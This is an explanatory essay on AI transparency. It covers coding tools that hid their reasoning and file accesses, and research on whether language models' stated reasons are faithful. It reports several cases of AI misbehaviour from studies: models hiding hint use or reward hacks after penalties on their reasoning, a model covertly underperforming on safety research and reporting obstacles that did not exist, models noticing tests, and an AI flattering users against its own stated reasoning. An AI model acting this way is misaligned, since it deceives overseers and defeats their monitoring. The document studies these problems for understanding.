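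Knowing the source of a disagreement could also help her with later patients. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it reaches its recommendations, because questioning those recommendations can improve their own practice. Spitzer and colleagues tested their radiologists only once, so the results cannot show whether anyone learned from GPT-4's reasoning. Lebovitz and colleagues warn, however, that even professionals who examine a program's results carefully may come to reproduce its errors if they routinely end up agreeing with it.

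## Developers whose AI tools began hiding their reasoning and actions

Unlike the radiologists at Urbanside, whose programs had never given reasons, many software developers were used to reading their AI tools' reasoning. They lost access to it in 2025 and 2026, when Google and Anthropic cut back what their tools displayed, and developers described in public what they could no longer do.

Some of these developers use coding agents, language models that can open files, run commands and edit a program without waiting for instructions at every step. Anthropic's Claude Code is one. A developer who supervises an agent can draw on three kinds of information:

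- **Actions:** which files the agent has opened, what it has searched for and what it has changed.
- **Reasoning:** the model's chain of thought.
- **Notice of changes:** what the company tells users when it alters the tool.

### Gemini's reasoning becomes a summary

Until May 2025, developers could read Gemini 2.5 Pro's full chain of thought in Google AI Studio, a website for testing Google's models. Google then replaced it with a summary. In *Massive Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ji_LingXuan called the change a "fundamental downgrade" and asked for an explanation.

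Other developers replied with examples of how they had used the full text. Some looked for the point where the model had misread a request, then reworded the request and tried again. One checked whether the model was following custom instructions in each response. Another used the reasoning to decide which parts of a long conversation to delete, because failed attempts distract the model. This developer also complained that nobody could check the bill anymore, since Google charges by the token (a short piece of text) and had hidden much of the text it was counting.

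Two users valued the reasoning because it was more candid than the answer. The model might write in its reasoning that the user was wrong but that it should stay positive, and then praise the user's idea in the answer.

Google's first reply asked developers to describe why they needed the full text. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, later gave a longer answer in *Massive Regression*, saying that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, which is for the general public. He accepted that developers had good uses for the reasoning and called restoring it in AI Studio "something we can explore".

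Developers who connect their own software to Gemini benefited from the summaries, because Google had stopped sending them any reasoning months earlier. Google also gave them "thought signatures", encrypted reasoning that their software can pass back to the model but they cannot read.

Some users thought Gemini's answers had also got worse. Kilpatrick called the summaries "purely cosmetic", because the model still reasoned in full and Google's software added the summary afterwards. But he acknowledged many reports that a recent version of the model did worse on certain tasks. These users may have noticed a real decline and blamed it on the summaries because they were the one change users could see.

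### "Read 3 files"

Before version 2.1.20, released in early 2026, Claude Code listed the files it opened and the patterns it searched for. The new version collapsed these details into lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern".

On the forum Hacker News, a chief technology officer explained why the file names mattered. In a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" may belong to unrelated parts of the business, and an agent can easily start in the wrong one. The officer wanted to see the first few file names to confirm that Claude was looking in the right place, then turn to other work. Another developer wrote that they had often known from the names when to interrupt and add information, which saved thousands of tokens. A developer who sees only "Read 3 files" can't tell whether the agent is reading the right ones or needs to be interrupted.

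The change was worse for a developer who uses a screen reader, software that reads the display aloud. The developer wrote, "I lost the ability to trust the tool." The condensed display gave too little information, and the detailed one gave far too much because the developer had to listen to every line, including those a sighted user could skip.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the tool's output had become overwhelming. Early versions could work unattended for less than 30 seconds, but newer ones often ran for minutes, hours or days. Anthropic's staff had tested the new display for over a month. Cherny said most users preferred it, but that Anthropic had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

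Anthropic kept the condensed display as the default but changed the optional "verbose mode" to list file names without the reasoning and other details, which users could still open with a keyboard shortcut. Many developers remembered verbose mode as a flood of text and thought Cherny had misunderstood them. He agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed the mode. In the same discussion, he wrote that Anthropic might be able to hide more as models improved and people trusted them more, "but I don't think we're there yet".

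Some developers preferred their own solution. Sawers (2026) reports in *Claude Code hid file-access data* that an open-source tool for observing the agent soon appeared.

File names let developers who knew the code judge the agent's choice in seconds, even though the names didn't explain it. The circles on CT scans gave chest radiologists similar help. The file names also recorded what the agent had actually done, whereas a chain of thought may not accurately reflect the agent's reasoning.

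### Claude Code stops showing its reasoning

Anthropic also cut back Claude Code's display of reasoning. In April 2026, Cherny described a feature, labeled with the date February 12, that hid the reasoning "since most people don't look at it". He wrote that the feature did not change how much the model reasoned, and that it sped up responses because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), version 2.1.89 stopped generating summaries by default in interactive sessions on April 1, though users could restore them with a setting. Anthropic's *Week 14* (2026), a digest of new features, lists this change under "Other wins".

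Developers described several uses for the reasoning that was now hidden. One sometimes stopped Claude when its reasoning was heading in the wrong direction, but more often read the reasoning after a failure to decide what to change before trying again. Another often realized while reading that the original request had left out an instruction. One developer used a program that searched unattended agents' reasoning for words such as "pragmatic", which tended to come before a poor shortcut, and interrupted the agents when those words appeared.

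The complaint reached a wider audience on May 27 through Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, for which she spoke to developers at Claude Code workshops in London. According to Tangermann's *Anthropic Customers Creeped Out by Its Newest Models*, the developers wondered who would be accountable if highly autonomous agents caused harm, and some pointed out that recent versions no longer showed a running chain of thought. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, told Olson that the system was "incredibly secure" and that the problem was poor communication more than a lack of controls.

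Wu's answer is partly right about the reasoning, because users had been able to turn the summaries back on since April. But the setting did not help developers who had not heard of it, and it did not restore the full text.

### Seven weeks of worse results

In early March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code's work had got worse. Anthropic explained why on April 23, about seven weeks later, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It blamed three separate changes:

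| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Work that users found less intelligent |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 to April 20 | Lower-quality code |

Anthropic made the first change because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, the lower setting was much faster and only slightly less capable.

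The bug came from an attempt to save computing costs. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made previous edits. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it at every step for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of the reasons for its actions. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because its servers had to process the conversation again after each deletion.

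The third change was an instruction for the model to keep its messages between actions to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Anthropic found no problem in several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

The complaints looked like ordinary variation at first because the changes affected different users at different times. Anthropic's own staff did not initially reproduce the problems, partly because the versions they were testing included unrelated experiments. Anthropic reversed the two deliberate changes, fixed the bug and reset subscribers' usage limits. It promised to have more staff use the public version, to test every change to the model's standing instructions more broadly, and to release risky changes gradually.

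LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes this as seven weeks of silent decline in which users assumed they were at fault. Anthropic did announce the first change in its release notes and in a message inside the program, so "silent" is not quite accurate for that change. Even so, one developer learned of it only after the results got worse, and lost about a day repairing the damage. Anthropic could not have warned users about the bug, because it did not know about it, but it could have told them sooner that it was investigating.

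Most users kept the lower setting even after Anthropic made it more visible. This suggests that few people will turn something back on when a company turns it off by default, so few may turn file names and summaries back on.

### Guessing at the cause

Users who don't know why a tool has changed tend to look for other changes around the same time. Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, posted the most detailed analysis of this kind. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that the analysis covered more than 6,800 coding sessions and nearly 235,000 actions by the agent. Cases in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day. The decline coincided with the hiding of Claude's reasoning.

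On Hacker News, a commenter who claimed to have written the report concluded that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning to about a tenth and hidden the text "so no one could notice". The two changes came within the same few weeks but may have had different causes. The commenter's inference is understandable, because reasoning is expensive to run and the hidden text would have revealed a cut.

Cherny denied that hiding the reasoning had reduced it. He pointed out that the logs on users' computers no longer contained the hidden reasoning, so anyone who analyzed them might think the model had reasoned less than it had. He attributed an estimated 67% drop in reasoning by late February to two changes. The model had set the length of its own reasoning since February 9, and Anthropic had lowered the default setting in early March, which was too late to explain a drop in February.

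The users were right about more than Cherny's answer suggested. One insisted that Claude was rushing to finish even on the high setting, so the new default could not be the whole explanation. Anthropic later found the bug, which could have caused some of this. But the commenter who mentioned a tenth of the reasoning had used the maximum setting, which the new default would not have affected, and described a month-long decline, while the bug began only on March 26. Anthropic's account may therefore leave part of this decline unexplained, although it doesn't support the accusation of a cover-up. If users had still had the full text of the reasoning, they could have measured its length before and after each change.

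Other users had simpler theories. Brunelle, in *The Claude Coding Vibes Are Getting Worse*, thought Anthropic was trying to save computing capacity because it had too many customers. Another developer suspected that Anthropic was secretly giving some customers a cheaper version of the model. A third replied that a tool updated once or twice on most workdays was bound to be unreliable at times, even without a conspiracy.

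Users of Cursor, another coding tool, had a similar problem in January 2026, when the chat stopped showing the names of files the tool read. In the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, one user guessed that the names were too long to display and planned to go back to version 2.2. Cursor's staff suspected an add-on that made many requests. Neither the user nor the staff treated the missing names as a deliberate choice, though the screen looked much as it later did in Claude Code.

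A user could have narrowed down the causes of Claude Code's decline by experiment. If Claude was still forgetful after she raised the reasoning setting, she could rule out the new default. If a fresh session solved the problem, she could suspect something that had built up in the old one. But she would have had no reason to suspect an hour's idle time. Even a full chain of thought might not have revealed that cause, because the fault was in the software around the model. Notice of the March 26 change would have given her a specific change to investigate.

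In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with some AI research without telling users when it did so. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. He objected to a model that could silently give worse answers to questions about designing AI chips. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic had disclosed that the limits existed, but a developer who got a poor answer could not have known whether a limit had caused it.

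### How many people left

In May 2025, one Gemini user announced that they had canceled their subscription and urged others to do the same. Fortune (2026) reported in April that several heavy users of Claude Code said they had canceled too. But in their replies to these complaints, the companies did not say how many users had left, and satisfied users have little reason to post about a tool.

The available evidence on usage points the other way, though it is weak. During the dispute over file names, Cherny wrote that a large number of engineers relied on Claude Code every day. In May, *Anthropic lands in London as AI-powered coding—and the anxieties around it—go mainstream* (Nolan, 2026) described both the use of AI for coding and worries about it as widespread. Developers can depend on a tool every day and still distrust it, especially if competing tools hide just as much.

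Both companies justified hiding the reasoning by saying that few people read it. They gave no numbers, and how often people read something is a poor measure of its value. A developer might ignore the reasoning in 99 sessions and need it in the hundredth to find out why the agent deleted the wrong file.

### Why companies hold information back

An agent that works for hours can produce more text than anyone could read, and a developer may miss an important line among thousands of routine ones. Planners of the Mars rovers had the same trouble with MAPGEN's longest explanations. Summaries are easier to read but take time and money to produce. Flamerix AI's *Claude Code burns ~15-20% of your tokens on a 3-word status line* estimates the token use of even a very short one.

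Companies also want to stop rivals from copying their models. A competitor can train a cheaper model to imitate another by using that model's output, a method called distillation. Full reasoning is especially valuable for this because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the answer. VentureBeat gives this as a competitive reason for Google's change and notes that OpenAI had hidden its models' raw reasoning earlier.

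Kilpatrick and Cherny did not mention copying in their replies, but many developers assumed it was the real reason. Companies' use of encryption gives some support to this view, since an optional setting to show the full reasoning would be enough if clutter were the only concern. Copying can't explain why Claude Code hid file names, though, since these come from the developer's own computer.

The third reason is that raw reasoning may mislead people. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't understand it, and that one model wrote 30 pages to solve a simple planning problem. He and his colleagues point to experiments in which models trained on false reasoning with correct answers learned to solve problems just as well as models trained on sound reasoning. A summary is easier to follow but may be no closer to what the model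 did. Kambhampati compares it to the tidy solution a teacher presents to the class after solving the problem with many false starts.

This is a good argument against treating the text as a faithful explanation, but many of the developers used it to catch misunderstandings. If the reasoning refers to "the test database" and the developer meant the live one, she can correct the mistake whether or not that sentence influenced the model's next action. She does risk stopping a run that was going well. One Claude Code user had often seen confused reasoning followed by the right action.

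None of these three reasons justifies failing to tell users about a change. A release note doesn't fill the screen during a task, and a company can announce a changed setting without giving rivals any reasoning to copy.

### What the tools show now

Willison notes that by August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all sending the chain of thought to customers' software in encrypted form. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) describes opening the logs that Claude Code had saved on his computer and finding a 600-character encrypted string where he had expected the reasoning. Only Anthropic can decrypt it. The text that users can open on screen is a summary, and customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full version. A developer can still record what she asked, what the agent did and what it answered, but she cannot promise a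 client a complete record of its reasoning.

Claude Code now condenses routine actions but shows more when the developer has to make a decision. In July, Anthropic replaced the raw text of each agent's latest action in the list of running agents with a short headline written by another program. If an agent is waiting for permission, the developer can open its entry and read the exact request. Since October 30, Claude Code has also not let users approve a recently blocked action unless they can read it in full, even if the only problem is that the window is too small.

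Anthropic expects people to supervise individual steps less closely. In Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Wu recalls that she used to read every permission request carefully and often refused, but she now delegates much more of the work. She also says that Anthropic releases new features only after enough of its own employees keep using them. That test may miss people whose needs differ from those employees' needs, such as the developer with the screen reader.

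Notices of changes have become very detailed. On November 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Code could again drop the model's earlier reasoning when a user resumed certain old conversations. A developer whose resumed session seems to have lost earlier context can now look up a likely cause, which nobody outside Anthropic could do in March. But she would have to find it among more than 20 entries for November 4.

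## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Some developers used their coding agents' reasoning to find out why an agent had gone wrong, before they lost access to it. The reasoning was useful for this only if it was connected to what the agent then did. Unlike MYCIN, which displayed the rules it had applied, a language model produces its reasons the same way it produces its answers, by predicting one piece of text after another. It can therefore write a convincing argument for an answer even when something else caused that answer.

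### The hint test

Researchers usually can't compare a model's stated reasons with its internal workings, so they test those reasons by changing the question. They ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer, say B. Then they ask it again with a hint added, such as that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint is the likely cause, because nothing else has changed. A faithful explanation would mention the professor. An explanation that argues for C only on its merits may be plausible, but it omits the likely cause of the switch.

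A model may also answer the same question differently on different runs, so researchers have to allow for switches that would have happened without the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in ten of those cases, or 25%. If the model makes four such switches by chance when the questions are repeated without a hint, the hint caused only about 36 of the 40, and the rate is closer to 10/36, or 28%.

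Turpin and colleagues (2023) used an early form of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions whose right answer was always (A), or told them which answer the user favored. These cues lowered accuracy on a set of 13 reasoning tasks by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the cues.

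Those models wrote out their reasoning only when a prompt asked for it. Developers train newer "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length before they answer, which could have made the written reasoning a better guide to their real reasons. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two of these models the hint test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up false arguments for those answers instead of saying they had used the hints.

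Someone reading Claude's reasoning to learn what had influenced these answers would have missed the hint three times out of four. The test covers only answers that a planted hint had changed, so the result doesn't mean that three quarters of Claude's reasoning was false.

### Newer models and disputed scores

In a 2026 test of several families of reasoning models, *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer. Three models mentioned the hint almost every time in their reasoning and almost never in their answers:

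| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

For these models, the information about the hint was in the text that many products now hide, so a user who saw only the answer would have had almost no sign of the hint.

These rates are much higher than the 25% and 39% from 2025, but they don't show that reasoning has become more faithful, because the models and the scoring differ. In *Lie to Me*, the rate depended heavily on the scoring method. A Claude Sonnet model judged 69.7% of the explanations faithful, while a combination of keyword searches and other language models gave 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most, by 43 points, about hints in which the user expressed an opinion. A model might write "the user suggests C" and then argue for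 C as if the suggestion had played no part, and it is unclear whether that counts as acknowledging the hint.

Across all the model families, explanations were less faithful when the hint applied social pressure than when using it meant breaking a rule. This could matter to operators, who often reveal their own opinions. If a physician writes that she suspects pneumonia and asks for a diagnosis, the model may argue for pneumonia from the patient's symptoms without mentioning that her remark decided its answer. She could then mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

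Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. Exame describes a July 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For example, the professor's remark might lead a model to look harder for evidence in favor of C, and the model might then choose C because of that evidence. The written argument would be a real part of how the model decided, although it would omit what started the search. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The omission matters most to an operator who wants to know whether the model would have chosen C without the professor's remark.

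Models may also behave differently in tests. In one of OpenAI's tests, six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In the sessions OpenAI analyzed from real use of its coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. Rates from artificial questions with planted hints may therefore be a poor guide to everyday work.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

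The hint test can show that a model left an influence out of its stated reasons, but not the steps by which it reached its answer. Anthropic's researchers traced some of these steps in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers built a second model that imitates the original but breaks its activations into "features", each of which responds to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 6. They mapped which features affected which others. To check the map, they suppressed or strengthened features in the original model and observed whether its output changed as the map predicted.

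One of their examples was how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the total, while the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. In simplified form, if the first path puts the total between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer has to be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add it to 3 and 5. This is a good justification, since anyone can follow it and confirm that 95 is right, but it is not a faithful explanation, because the researchers found no such procedure in the model. The model presumably learned to describe addition from people's descriptions and separately developed its own way of adding.

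The model's account of its method could mislead someone who wants to know when the model will fail. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a person who believed the account might expect the model to add 12-digit numbers as reliably as shorter ones. Someone who knew about the two paths would want to test that.

Tracing is still far from a routine tool for operators. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The second model captures only part of what the original does. Anthropic reported that a prompt of only a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyze, which is too long for an operator to wait for the reasons behind one decision.

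### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. In reinforcement learning, a grader rewards a model for good results. Models sometimes find shortcuts, known as reward hacks, that earn the reward without completing the task. For example, a model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers but fails on other inputs.

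In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that words associated with reward hacking appeared 61% less often by the end of the run, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

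Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run. If the shortcuts themselves increased at the same rate, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. On that assumption, the number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how often hacking-related words appeared would have seen a large improvement while the problem grew.

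This was a small run that did not contribute to any model Google released. But in a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This makes it more likely that the penalty, and not some other effect of long training, caused the model in the penalized run to stop mentioning shortcuts.

Models can also conceal why their work is poor. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers, for example by abandoning working solutions or reporting obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's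 finding that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like work on capabilities. In most of the original sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, says the gap was still 4.7 points after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases in which the reasoning stated an intention to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points once OpenAI also excluded every case with a brief ethical doubt. The chain of thought therefore contained a clue to the problem but seldom the decision itself. In an experiment that trained a model to evade monitoring, for instance, Astra withheld a fix for some code without saying so. OpenAI's simplest explanation was that Astra was overly cautious about such work, but the company held that a model with safety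 concerns should state its limits or refuse openly. Researchers who receive a refusal know that the work is unfinished, whereas hidden underperformance can convince them that a sound method doesn't work.

### Leaving the reasoning unpenalized

The simplest remedy is for developers to reward or penalize only a model's actions and answers, not its reasoning. They may still read the reasoning to look for problems, but they don't use what they find as a training signal. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for making its reasoning sound more innocent.

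By March 2025, OpenAI had found a reason not to penalize models for the reasoning they write out. Windows Central's *Has AI gone rogue?* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o read the reasoning of an unreleased model as it worked on coding exercises. The model wrote openly about its shortcuts, such as ending a program early to avoid the work. When the researchers penalized such reasoning, the model's behavior seemed to improve, but it kept taking some shortcuts and hid its intentions.

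Google now follows the same policy. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes the company's statement that "we avoid training directly against our monitors" and reports that Google considers reading the chain of thought one of its most effective ways to detect misbehavior.

A company can break the policy through carelessness. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the grader in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. Google's run was also an accident. A policy against penalizing the reasoning is useful only if the company can detect when its own software violates it.

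Even without mistakes in training, penalizing a model's answers may indirectly affect its reasoning, because the same network produces both. Mowshowitz suggests this indirect pressure as one possible reason chains of thought are becoming harder to monitor.

Models are also getting better at controlling how they word their reasoning. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that most of the 13 or more models in one study followed instructions about this wording less than 10% of the time. One model, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI warned that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

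Leaving the reasoning alone can at best preserve any existing connection between it and the model's behavior. It does not lead the model to mention an influence it would otherwise omit.

### Training models to describe what influenced them

Developers could instead train models to report what influences their answers. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes one such method, verbalization fine-tuning. Researchers at the company Scale first train a model on examples in which the reasoning includes an open statement that a cue in the question, such as the professor's opinion, is affecting the answer. They then train the model with reinforcement learning that rewards following the cue even if the answer is wrong.

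Like other models in the experiment, this one learned to follow the cues, but it nearly always wrote that it was doing so. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6% of the model's responses were undetected reward hacks, compared with 88% without the extra training. The researchers tested the model on kinds of cues it had not seen during verbalization training, so it had learned more than a few fixed phrases.

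The method makes the shortcuts visible but does not prevent them, so someone still has to read the reasoning and reject the answer. The model may also have learned to mention conspicuous cues rather than to detect what influenced it, which is harder. To check this, researchers would have to count how often it says a cue influenced it when the cue had no effect. A planted remark is also a simple influence to describe because it can appear in a sentence, unlike the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add numbers.

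Other researchers have trained models to describe calculations. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as apartments by giving each feature a particular weight. They drew the weights at random, so the model could not find them by guessing what people usually want. In an invented example, natural light might count three times as much as quiet. An apartment that scores 8 for light and 2 for quiet would get

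3 × 8 + 1 × 2 = 26,

and would beat one that scores 5 for light and 9 for quiet, which gets 24. The researchers then asked the model how much each feature mattered to it. Because they knew the weights it had learned, they could check its answers, and these were fairly accurate. Training on correct descriptions made them more accurate, including for decisions that the model had not learned in this way.

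In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own internal workings, using descriptions from tools that analyze those workings as the correct answers. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions about their own features and about which words had influenced an output. They generally answered these questions better than other models given the same training did, which suggests they were using some access to their own workings.

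Both methods need a source of correct descriptions. Plunkett and colleagues had one because they had chosen the weights themselves. For ordinary decisions, developers would have to rely on incomplete analysis tools, and a model trained to match such a tool will also learn its errors. An operator cannot tell from a fluent description whether the case is like the training examples or the model is guessing about something new.

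### Reading explanations from activations

A model's activations may contain information that never appears in its text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. An investigator could ask, for example, whether the other model is pursuing a goal it has not mentioned, without relying on that model's own account or its cooperation.

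In one test, the researchers applied the reader model to models that had learned to give clues to a secret word without ever writing it. The reader model could often recover the word from their activations, even though it had not been trained on activations from models with added secrets. It matched or beat earlier methods on most of the study's tasks.

But the reader is also a language model, and it will produce a fluent answer even if the activations don't contain one. It may base that answer on the general topic, so its answers also need to be checked for faithfulness. Information can also be present in the activations without affecting the decision. A medical model's activations might reveal that the patient is 80, but an investigator would still have to change that information and see whether the diagnosis changed.

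Few operators could use the method themselves, because companies that sell access to their models don't normally give customers the activations. The method also isn't ready to replace reading the chain of thought. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as writing that the ability to monitor this text "has no good substitute now".

### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

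An explanation should help people predict what the system will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models' explanations do this. If a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, the explanation did not describe how the model decides. The researchers collected many such follow-up questions and counted how often readers' predictions were right.

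The score needs a baseline, since people can often predict an answer without an explanation, simply because they know the right one. Suppose a reader predicts 70 of a model's next 100 answers correctly without seeing its explanations and 85 after seeing them. There was room for 30 more correct predictions, and the explanations supplied 15 of them, so the gain is

(85 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 50%.

A negative result would mean that the explanations had misled the reader.

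Chen and colleagues found that explanations from 2023 language models, including GPT-4, often led people to wrong predictions about how the models would answer other questions. The accuracy of these predictions did not correlate with how convincing the explanations were. Training models on people's ratings can therefore make their explanations more persuasive without making them more informative.

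Developers could use the score to train models as well as test them, by rewarding explanations that help a reader predict the model's answers. The results would depend heavily on the follow-up questions. An explanation might predict the answers to nearby questions well but fail in unusual cases, where an operator most needs it. An explanation can also score well without being faithful. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 is unfaithful, but anyone who believed it would correctly predict the model's answers to most short sums.

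Many operators may not need a model's stated reasons to be its real ones. Someone deciding when to overrule a system can use any explanation that predicts its mistakes, even if the explanation is wrong about what causes them. But a developer who has to repair the system needs to know the actual causes.

### What readers do with fluent reasons

Few people will test a model's explanation before they act on it. Its effect on their decisions depends on how they respond when the model is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in three experiments with university students in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

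In the first, 27 students solved difficult visual puzzles in three steps. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation, which was either written or a heat map. They could change their own answer after seeing each. The explanations made the students more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

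In the other experiments, the researchers gave each group of 20 students a different kind of help with ten questions. The AI answered six of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. Some students saw the AI's answer with a written explanation. Others saw the probability it gave to each possible answer. The researchers counted how often students accepted a right answer and how often they replaced a wrong one with the correct answer. They did this once with visual puzzles and once with logic questions like those used in US law school admissions.

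| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

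Accuracy can be calculated from the other two columns, because 60% of the AI's answers were right. For logic questions with a written explanation, it is 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5, or about 72.5%.

On the puzzles, students given fluent explanations corrected a mistake in 13 of 80 chances, compared with 30 of 80 for students given bare probabilities. But the overall test across the four kinds of help fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The two groups also weren't judging the same mistakes, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a network designed for such puzzles supplied the probabilities.

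The logic questions produced the opposite result. Students with explanations written by ChatGPT-5 corrected the most errors and were significantly more accurate than every other group. They also did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit written problems. A student can check each step of an argument against the text of the question, much as chest radiologists compared a circled spot with the neighboring slices of a scan. Matching a paragraph to a pattern of shapes is harder. The probabilities also varied in quality. On the puzzles, the AI often spread its probability over several answers, but on the logic questions it was often almost certain and wrong. A confidence figure is a useful warning only if it is lower when the system is likely to be wrong. The experiments also used different models, so the results can't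 show which of these differences mattered most.

Even the best group corrected no more than half of the AI's mistakes. Nobody measured whether the explanations were faithful. A student trying to catch a wrong answer to a logic question needs an argument whose flaws she can see, whether or not that argument describes how the model decided.

Other recent experiments agree better with the puzzle results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who saw only an AI's predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Explanations made people follow more predictions overall, but in some cases they increased the following of wrong predictions at least as much as right ones, so accuracy did not improve. Fewer people were more accurate than the AI when its explanations were persuasive.

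The kind of supporting information can also affect how well people check an AI's answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers against a document. Some also received the most relevant passages, and others received a language model's explanation, which included a recommended decision. Both kinds of help made checking more efficient. But the explanation increased people's trust in the AI and their reliance on it, and they missed more of the AI's errors. The passages reduced reliance, and for longer answers people tended to accept too little of what the AI said.

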